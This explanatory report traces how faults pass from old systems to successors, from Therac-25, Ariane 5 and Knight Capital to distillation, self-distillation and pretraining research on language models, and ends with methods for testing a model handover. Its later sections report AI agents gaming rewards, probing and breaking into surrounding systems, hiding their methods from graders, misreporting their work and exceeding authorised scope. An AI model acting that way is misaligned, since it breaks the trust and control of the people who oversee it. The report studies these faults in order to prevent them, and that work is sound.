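The Tyler hospital took its machine out of service the day after the accident. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and said an overdose was impossible. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL also said it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated a suspected one in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose. Hager shut the machine down at once, and he and the operator practised until they could reproduce the fault at will. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it restarted its evaluations before it understood what had gone wrong.

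AECL was better placed than any single hospital to recognize the problem, because it received complaints from different hospitals. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked it to make several changes, including one that would have stopped operators from resuming treatment with a single key after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL only cut the number of times they could do this from five to three. Four of the six overdoses came after the regulator's request. The requested change might not have prevented the first dose at Tyler, but it would probably have prevented the second.

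The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let the Therac-25 onto the market as equivalent to existing products, which spared it more rigorous testing. In the mid-1980s the agency could recommend a recall but not force one, according to *FDA*, a teaching page from Computing Cases. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it with a temporary fix. AECL had told them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts underneath.

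This blocked the known route to an overdose, but there were others. In January 1987 a machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient, and the FDA attributed the accident to a different software defect. In February, 20 months after the first overdose, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use. AECL eventually added a circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing one bug at a time was a mistake, because "there is always another software bug".

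### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The rocket measured its movement with a guidance unit and carried an identical one as a backup. Part of each unit's software aligned it before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, that part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown halted at the last moment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its builders kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

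The software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed well below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and 36.7 seconds into the sequence the value no longer fitted. The engineers had identified seven values that might cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing they could not get too large.

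The units' specification required a processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup shut down first, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

Only about two seconds passed between the failure of the units and the break-up, so nobody could have intervened in flight. The project partners could have found the fault years earlier, but they agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the requirements for the guidance units, so nobody tested the units against it. They also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software imitations instead, partly because they considered the units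 already proven. After the accident, a simulation with the real software and flight path reproduced the failure.

The rocket was lost because both guidance units shut down automatically. Both were in working order, and the Board points out that they could have kept sending their best estimates. The designers had assumed that an error meant a broken part, in which case shutting down and switching to the backup makes sense. But a rocket in flight needs guidance, so shutting down both units was more dangerous than continuing with an imperfect number. Anyone who builds an automatic shutdown into an AI system also needs to work out what will happen when every copy stops at once.

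### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million through errors made in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

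Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when it had filled an order.

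To prepare for a new stock exchange programme, Knight wrote code in July 2012 to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the code, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

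The staff did not know which server was at fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural response when trouble starts right after a release. The table shows why removing it made matters worse.

| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| New | Handled normally | Sent to the new programme |
| Old | Handled normally | Power Peg starts and doesn't stop |

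The old code had been harmless in July because Knight was not sending it flagged orders. On 1 August flagged orders kept arriving, so every server that Knight rolled back to the old code began to mishandle them, as the eighth server was already doing. If the servers shared the orders equally, the rollback exposed up to eight times as many orders to the fault.

Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router. Senior staff saw huge positions building up when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. The delay cost about $10 million a minute on average. Disconnecting would have held up some customers' orders, but that would surely have cost less. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight also had no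 equivalent of the kill function that EU rules now require of trading firms.

Knight had an even better chance to catch the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Having a colleague check the installation would also have cost almost nothing. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had lost in the market.

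### When the old safeguard goes and the fault stays

The three accidents show how a fault can remain harmless in one system and become dangerous in the next. At AECL, this happened because a safeguard was removed. The accidents cannot show how often reuse goes wrong, because nobody investigates reused software that works. Rewriting everything carries risks too, and Knight's trouble began with new code.

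Suppose the software fault arose once in 10,000 treatments on the Therac-20, and the hardware interlocks caught all but one in 1,000 of these faults. There would be one injury in 10 million treatments, and the software would look safe. Without the interlocks, the same software would cause one injury in 10,000 treatments. The old safety record reflected the software and the interlocks together, so it gave AECL no reason to think that the software was safe alone. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a property of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

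Much the same applies to trained systems, because developers and customers surround models with filters, monitors and limits on what their tools can do. Suppose a hospital's booking agent sometimes tries to put two patients in the same operating theatre at once, and the booking system rejects the second booking. The hospital's records show no double bookings. If it then buys a booking system without that check, because the agent seems never to have needed it, two patients will sometimes arrive for the same slot. The hospital could have found the problem by counting rejected bookings, just as the blown fuses in Chicago were evidence of a fault before anyone understood them.

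Such an independent safeguard matters more for a trained model than for ordinary code, at least until tests without it show that the new model no longer has the old fault. Once AECL's engineers could reproduce the Tyler fault, they could find the lines responsible and change them. A developer usually has to correct a model by training it further, which may not remove the fault completely and may alter other behaviour. Even with conventional software, engineers have been slow to keep safeguards independent. Leveson observes in her 2017 retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

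### When an old assumption meets a new setting

Ariane 4's software depended on an assumption about speed that was true for that rocket, and Knight's old code depended on nobody sending it flagged orders. In both cases, people changed those conditions while the code did the same thing as before.

This can happen with trained models too, and their assumptions are much harder to find. After the explosion, the Inquiry Board recommended that engineers list every assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each against the equipment's limits. Engineers can do that for a number that must not exceed 32,767. A model's assumptions come from its training data, so nobody writes them down. If a hospital for adults trains a triage model and a children's hospital adopts it, the code contains no line requiring patients to be over 18.

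The failure may also be harder to spot. The guidance units at least detected an error, whereas a triage model will usually rank a baby as readily as an adult, without reporting an error. But a model rarely has a hard limit beyond which it stops working, and one trained on varied data may cope with a change that would break fixed code. A trained system is therefore less likely to fail all at once, as Ariane 5 did, and more likely to give somewhat worse answers for months before anyone notices.

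### When the backup has the same defect

Having two units protected Ariane against random breakdowns. If each unit had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down, both would do so on only one flight in a million. But both ran the same software, so any flight that triggered a software fault in one would trigger it in the other.

The same is true of a standby copy of an AI model. It helps if a server fails, but it has the same weights and so the same weaknesses. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the copies may not fail at the same moment, but this randomness does not make one copy an independent check on the other. A model from another developer is a better backup, though different models can also share errors. For the hospital's booking agent, the theatre list that staff print every evening is better still, because it does not depend on a model.

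Unlike Knight, an AI developer that has kept an earlier model's weights can restore exactly the model that worked before. OpenAI did this successfully when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. But an agent also depends on instructions, tools and records, which may have changed since the replacement took over. Suppose the old booking agent read priority 1 as "routine", and the hospital redefined it as "urgent" when it installed the new one. If the hospital restores the old agent without converting the records, the agent will postpone the most urgent operations first when the schedule is full. The hospital should pause all automatic bookings before a rollback and test the old agent on a copy of the current records before letting it change real ones.

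## How does a trained model pass its faults to its successor?

Developers rarely build a new AI model from scratch. They reuse training data, grading software and often the same partly trained model, because these are expensive to make. Engineers can find an inherited fault in ordinary software by reading the code, but a trained model's fault can come from material that looks harmless to everyone who checks it. Deleting the old model's weights may not keep the fault out of the new one.

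### Five routes from one model to the next

A fault can reach a successor at any stage of training. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a piece of writing but is not yet a usable assistant. The developer then turns the base model into a product by training it further, on example answers and by trial and reward. The developer can make several products from one base model.

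| Route | How the fault reaches the successor | How a developer could close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Both models start from the same weights, faults included | Start from a different base model |
| Same training data | Bad examples have the same effect on the second model as on the first | Find the bad examples and remove them |
| The predecessor's outputs | The successor learns to imitate the old model's answers | Get the answers from people or from a different model |
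| Same reward or grader | A grader that rewarded a bad shortcut rewards it again | Repair the grader |
| Public text about earlier models | The successor reads about misbehaving AI and learns to expect such behaviour from an AI | Filter the text, or add text about well-behaved AI |

Suppose a hospital's old booking agent gives later dates to patients who need an interpreter, because the staff whose bookings it learned from did the same. If the hospital trains a new agent on either the staff's bookings or the old agent's, the new agent will probably give those patients later dates too.

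Bad data can also cause faults in areas it doesn't cover. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a model further only on insecure computer code, and the model then endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A developer who reuses such data for the next model should expect a similar result, and may not think to check a model trained to write code for political extremism.

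A faulty reward can affect several models in a row. According to Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem*, a secondary account of a post by OpenAI, ChatGPT began to mention goblins much more often with GPT-5.1. The article links the habit to a reward signal and to one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. OpenAI later instructed its coding tool not to mention goblins unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction may suppress the habit, but it does not change the model's weights or correct the reward.

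### How unrelated data can carry a trait

The most surprising way a model can pass a fault to its successor is through its outputs, because even answers that do not show the fault can transmit it. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, to give the student the abilities of an older or larger model.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. As Askin and colleagues describe the design, Cloud's team took a teacher model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered its output to remove any trace of the preference, then trained a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

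A person could read every line of those numbers and find nothing wrong. They can still pass on a preference for owls because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. Training it to prefer owls changes some of the weights it also uses to write numbers, so its numbers change slightly too. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by making part of the same change, which also gives it a preference for owls.

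A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show this. Its number answer is *a*, and its preference for owls is *a* + *b*.

| | *a* | *b* | Number answer | Preference for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, after training on owls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Student from the same start, after training on the teacher's number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Another student, before training | 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
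| The same student, after training on the teacher's number | 1 | −5 | 1 | −4 |

Training on owls raises both of the teacher's weights equally, because both count equally towards the preference. This also raises its number answer from 0 to 1. The first student learns only to match that number, but it also gains half of the teacher's preference. The second student learns the same number from a different starting point, and its preference moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

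Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about how a student model picks up a teacher model's traits. In the theorem, the teacher takes one small training step away from a starting model, and a student with exactly the same starting weights takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. The student then either moves towards the teacher's trait or doesn't move, whatever the training prompts are about.

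The proof is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be the matrix that gives the change in outputs for any small change in weights. The teacher's outputs change by *Jd*, and the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of *d* and that step is therefore proportional to *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which is never negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher.

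The theorem covers one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands, and it does not predict how much of a trait will pass. It also requires both models to start from the same weights. A successor built from its predecessor's base model comes close to meeting this condition. A rival's model, built on a different base, should be much less exposed to this effect, though it can still copy faults that are visible in the answers.

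### How much misalignment passes, and what controls it

Askin and colleagues measured the effect under three methods of distillation, using open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They made each teacher by training a well-behaved model on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Each student started from the same well-behaved model and learned from the teacher on ordinary prompts.

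- In plain imitation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's written answers.
- In full distillation, it trains on the same answers but also learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each word the student chose.

For the first two methods, the researchers had another model remove any bad answers from the training data. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Before training, it gave misaligned answers in 6.7% of tests, while its teachers averaged 83.3%. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent as well as harmful, untruthful or unhelpful.

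| Method | Misaligned answers after training on general prompts | After training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 58% | 26% |
| Full distillation | 72% | 28% or 32% (two reported averages) |
| On-policy distillation | 67% | 25% |

The on-policy result is the most important for developers, who increasingly use this method. The student never trained on text written by the teacher, so there was none to inspect. The researchers also tried deleting the student's own misaligned answers before each update, which removed 15 to 20% of them. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter. A developer therefore needs to know whether the teacher is sound, because inspecting the training text is not enough.

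To separate the teacher's influence from the data's, the researchers had one model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. The choice of teacher mattered far more in this test than which model wrote the answers. A teacher misaligned in medical tutoring produced students that gave misaligned answers in 52.8% of tests when it taught from data in its own area, and in 51.7% when it taught from answers by a model misaligned in sports summaries. When the two models swapped roles, the figure fell to 12.8%.

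The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the students picked up. Students trained on maths problems picked up much less than those trained on general prompts, although they trained on more than six times as many prompts. Even when the answers came from the maths collection's own answer key, so that only the teacher's probabilities could transmit the misalignment, students gave misaligned answers in about 22% of tests, more than three times the starting rate. Using a suspect old model only to teach maths therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

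Misalignment also spread more easily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. In the experiment with the medical tutoring teacher, the student gave misaligned answers in 45% of finance tutoring tests and 26% of sports summary tests.

These teachers were far worse than any model a company would knowingly use, so the percentages do not predict how much a commercial model would pass on to its successor. A teacher that misbehaves in one answer in 1,000 would presumably pass on much less. But the experiments show that the usual precaution, reading the data and deleting what looks bad, can fail.

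### When a sound model teaches itself

In Askin and colleagues' experiments, someone first had to make a faulty teacher. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with models that refused harmful requests and found that the models could lose this habit by learning from themselves.

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. As teacher, it is given a request with an extra remark, such as a hint or a correction. As student, it is given only the request and learns to answer as though it had also been given the remark. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. Developers are interested in this method because it can improve a model without human supervision.

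The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The remark was a fixed phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Each round used one request and one answer, and the researchers went through the 20 requests repeatedly. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe questions. The table shows how often two models with 14 billion weights complied after training in which the teacher wrote the answers.

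| Training | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful requests, with the remark "Excellent" | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful requests, with comments from a friendly simulated user | Not reported | Up to 64% |
| Specially selected harmless requests, with the remark "Excellent" | 70% | 83% |

The simulated user had instructions to accept refusals and praised the early ones, but the models still became more compliant. The effect was usually weaker when the student wrote the answers, though "Excellent" still raised compliance to between 47% and 57%.

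Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the change. Suppose the remark raises the chance of a helpful opening from 1% to 1.2%. The model then learns to open helpfully 1.2% of the time without the remark. If each further round also multiplied the chance by 1.2, it would reach about 6% after 10 rounds and 38% after 20, though no single round would look alarming. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits their measurements, in which the updated models differed from the original mainly in the first words of their answers.

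Mixing random harmless requests with the harmful ones, the obvious remedy, gave no protection. The remark "Do not help with my request" caused no comparable erosion, but a developer could hardly use it to train a helpful assistant. Random harmless requests on their own did no damage. The harmless requests that did cause damage, shown in the table's last row, came from a method that estimates how far each request would push the model towards unsafe answers. The researchers suggest that a developer could use the same method to screen out such requests, as a first and rather loose safeguard.

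The headline figures are peaks, because they come from the pass where each model's combined score on two safety tests was worst. Compliance is also a broad measure. On StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful an answer is, the models trained on selected harmless requests scored only 21% and 24%. The study covers only two families of models.

Even so, two results should worry developers. The trained models performed as well as before at maths and following instructions, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change. The effect also grew with model size, from the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) to the largest (32 billion), where compliance rose by 64 percentage points. These results don't show whether the trend continues in the much larger models that companies sell.

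### What models learn from text about AI

A fault can also pass to a later model through published text. Journalists and researchers describe what one model did wrong, and later models train on those descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects the models trained on it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the text about AI.

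They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor, and the misaligned action is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own values. Only some of the scenarios matched the subjects of documents that the researchers had written for training. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

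| Text about AI in the training data | Questions matching the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary web text about AI appears to make models somewhat worse, since removing most of it lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding more documents about misaligned AI had only a small further effect, and none on the other questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, although they made up only about 1% of the training data.

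Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra accounts of misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. But when they added such accounts late in general training, some of the harm lasted.

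Future models will probably train on accounts of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026. These results are a poor reason to keep such incidents quiet. Extra text about misaligned AI did limited damage when it was spread through training, and a developer can add examples of AI behaving well, though this lowers scores on ability tests by two to four percentage points. But the models were small, and the researchers could do only one training run for most comparisons. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well for hours with real tools.

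### How OpenAI's internal model learned to cheat

OpenAI's investigation of the internal research model behind most of the July incident offers evidence from commercial training. OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to it. Most of the cheating was simple, such as finding answers on public websites. In a more elaborate case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did.

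Two other habits grew in one of the training runs. Agents increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when a tool they needed was missing or broken, and some received rewards for tasks they completed that way. They also shared more data with agents that should have been working separately, a habit OpenAI believes began with training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.

OpenAI writes that rewarding this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did later. The model cheated in training and then in the evaluations that led to the break-in, which fits this explanation. But the caution is justified, because OpenAI's account does not include the stronger test of comparing the model with one trained in the same way but without rewards for cheating.

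It is also unclear how much of this could reach OpenAI's later models. OpenAI says a training run "contributed to" the internal model, which could mean that the run supplied weights, data or both. Even with the weights quarantined, the habit could spread through training data the model had already produced or through the graders that rewarded its cheating. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's released models inherited the habit through either route, nor is there good evidence that they didn't.

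OpenAI plans fixes for most of the five routes. It will do more to filter data written by models, and will test internal models for misalignment when using them as teachers. New graders will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and will reward agents for stopping when a task is broken. OpenAI will also add more material on safe behaviour to general training.

The evidence supports some of these measures better than others. Testing the teachers and repairing the graders address likely sources of the fault. Filtering looks weaker, because misalignment got through the filters in Askin and colleagues' experiments. They cite a study of realistic training for commercial use in which removing episodes of cheating from the data did not prevent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found some support for adding material on safe behaviour, although their models were far smaller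 than OpenAI's.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the base model OpenAI kept

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without first asking the user.

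According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before it has finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training against laziness may have made the model more willing to overstep, but the reports do not establish this, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause.

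Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, with further training that rewards the correct behaviour. Whether the next version inherits the fault depends on what OpenAI keeps. If it returns to the base model, it discards everything that later training added, including any fault that arose there. If it continues from GPT-6.1 Astra itself, the next version starts with the fault, and further training has to remove it. Digital Trends writes that OpenAI will keep refining "the underlying model", which could mean either model.

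The reports also don't show that the base model caused the fault, which could instead have come from later data or a grader. OpenAI could narrow this down by giving the same base model two different courses of further training. If the fault appeared after both, the likely source would be the base model or something else the two courses shared. If it appeared after only one, the later training would be the more likely source.

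In this case, OpenAI also caught a fault in the successor before any customer used it. It compared the new model with the old one, found the new one worse in important ways, and cancelled a planned release.

### Faults that successors lose

Developers train against the faults they know about, so a successor often behaves better than its predecessor. OpenAI claims to have patched the vast majority of the ways of cheating it has observed. This is the company's own assessment and does not cover cheating that nobody has noticed, but so much effort has probably achieved some improvement.

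Askin and colleagues found that misalignment could be easier to remove than to pass on. When they retrained misaligned models on good answers from one narrow area, misaligned answers usually fell to nearly zero, even if the original fault came from a different area. A well-behaved teacher also brought misaligned students back close to their original level, whereas a misaligned teacher had only partly corrupted its students. The researchers suggest this is because the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment. The results cover models only just after retraining, so they are weak evidence that the repair would last.

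Tice and colleagues provide better evidence of a fault that did not return. They took the ordinary base model, which had chosen the misaligned action in 45% of the matching questions, and trained it on documents about well-behaved AI for about the last 1% of its general training. They then gave it the same further training as the other models, including more than two million conversations, most of them unrelated to the fault. Afterwards, it chose the misaligned action about 15% of the time. The ordinary model without the extra documents still chose it 34% of the time, even with an instruction that lowers that rate.

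The repair therefore survived a long period of training for other purposes, as a repair in a commercial model would have to. It was incomplete, and the test consisted only of written choices. Tice and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models given new training drifted back towards habits from their general training. A correction made only in the final stage of training may therefore be less durable than one made earlier.

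### Telling removal from concealment

When a fault disappears from a model's test results, training may have removed it or may have taught the model not to show it, because a grader can penalise only what it detects. Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the grader detects 80 of them. Training with that grader may eliminate those 80 and leave the other 20, which still earn rewards. If the developer then tests the agent with the same grader, it will find no cheating, although the agent still cheats on 20 tasks and may start to do so more often. A successor trained with the same grader would also learn to cheat in ways the grader misses.

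OpenAI found that the models in the July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide from an automated grader how they had got an answer. It saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and the attempts it observed did not change the records that its graders and monitors read. The models also openly described the deception in their written reasoning, which made it easy to find. Punishing a model for what it writes there could remove that evidence without stopping the behaviour.

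A model's surroundings can hide a fault without removing it. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily its models would break into the systems around them, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This protects ChatGPT's users, but the weights were the same in both tests, so the tendency remained for anyone who ran the model without those instructions. The Therac-20's interlocks similarly hid a software fault.

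A developer can often prove that a fault was hidden rather than removed by making it return, whether by changing the instructions, setting an unfamiliar kind of task or training the model a little more on harmless material. If the fault does not return, the developer still cannot fully prove that it is gone, because nobody may have tried the right conditions. Confidence that it is gone should grow with the number and variety of attempts to bring it back, particularly when the people making them use graders that played no part in the training.

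OpenAI is now training its models against the specific habits it found in the internal model and has used the same incident to improve the monitors that detect them. The next model will probably show few of those habits in tests, whether OpenAI has removed them or only hidden them. There would be stronger evidence of removal if the model also stopped and asked for help on impossible tasks that looked nothing like the ones in its training.

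## How can a handover be tested before the old system is gone?

The best time to compare a successor with its predecessor is while both are still running. For a customer, that is usually the period between the retirement notice and the shutdown, which is often about 60 days.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a method for moving commercial products to new language models, estimates that customers face such a move roughly every 12 months. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, advises treating a change of model as a full release of the product, because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently.

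### Six steps from the old system to the new

Suppose a hospital's triage system marks each emergency patient as urgent or not urgent, and its model is due to retire. A careful replacement has six steps:

1. The hospital carries over the record of known faults. Staff turn every complaint, override and near miss into a test case, including faults that another program used to block. If the old system ranked feverish babies too low, the new one has to rank the same babies.
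2. It runs both systems on the same cases. It starts with past patients whose outcomes it knows, then moves to new arrivals, with nurses seeing only the old system's answers.
3. It releases the new system in stages, perhaps on one shift at one site before the rest.
4. It keeps a rollback and rehearses it. The old system must still work with the current records, since Knight Capital's return to its old code made its losses worse.
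5. It names one person who signs off. That person should not be the one who chose the new system, and should sign a list of the faults that remain.
6. Only then does it retire the old system.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio tests a new model. Staff run a set of test tasks on it, rewrite the instructions for tasks that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then check that the product's existing work still runs properly, and add tests if it doesn't. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, which would use up a 60-day notice period, but the method cut the time to a couple of weeks.

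Repeating the tests until everything passes may leave staff with instructions that suit those particular tests, so the hospital should set aside some cases that nobody uses until the end.

A staged release finds common faults much more easily than rare ones. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hospital that sees 200 emergency patients a day and sends a tenth of them through the new system would take 150 days to reach that number. It can find rare faults sooner by testing the new system on the kinds of patient most likely to reveal them.

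The hospital also depends on its supplier for some of this. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for assessing what AI providers disclose, and several would suit a purchasing contract. They include whether the old and new versions overlap, whether the provider repeats its safety evaluation after an update, and whether it describes how the versions differ in what they refuse to do.

### What a gain of three points can hide

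Suppose senior doctors have established which of 1,000 past patients were urgent, and the hospital runs both systems on those patients. The old system gets 100 wrong and the new one 70, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old system wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Despite the three-point gain, the new system repeats 50 of the old system's errors and makes 20 new ones. Nurses may have learned to watch for the old errors, but they have no experience of the new ones. The average also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. If 60 of the patients are children and all 20 new errors involve children, the new system is wrong about at least a third of the children.

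If the two systems made their errors independently, they would share only about seven (10% × 7% × 1,000). They share 50, which makes the old system a poor check on the new one. If the hospital kept the old system as a second opinion and a nurse reviewed every disagreement, the nurse would see 70 cases and find 20 errors by the new system, but would miss the 50 errors on which both systems agree. With independent errors, the same check would catch about 63 of the new system's 70 errors.

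A rollback would not fix the 50 shared errors either. It would remove the 20 new errors but bring back the 50 that the new system had corrected.

To find shared errors, people have to examine cases on which the systems agree. Both systems are wrong in 50 of those 930 cases, or about one in 19. If doctors reviewed 100 of the 930 cases, chosen at random, they would expect to find about five errors and would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. They should judge each patient before seeing the systems' answer, so that it does not influence them.

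Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) illustrates the term with image recognition. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. In the hospital's test, it is 20 out of 900, or 2.2%.

The rate can be much higher. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one programming test, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Some negative flips involved easy questions. One model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

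Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that an answer had flipped. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and code, it more often helped to also compare the probabilities that the two models gave to the same answer. No sign worked best everywhere. They suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, which requires keeping it running. The method also needs access to the models' internal numbers, which customers of closed models don't have.

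### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

The hospital might hope to avoid shared errors by buying its new model, or a model to check it, from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this helps less than one would expect. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another.

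When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection.

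Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrates weaker models. It underrates stronger models because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. If the hospital's old system graded the new one, it would report 93% accuracy, which happens to be the true figure, but it would miss 50 real errors and mark 50 correct answers as wrong. The total score could therefore be correct even if the review was very poor.

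Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. For yes-or-no answers, the measure reduces to:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

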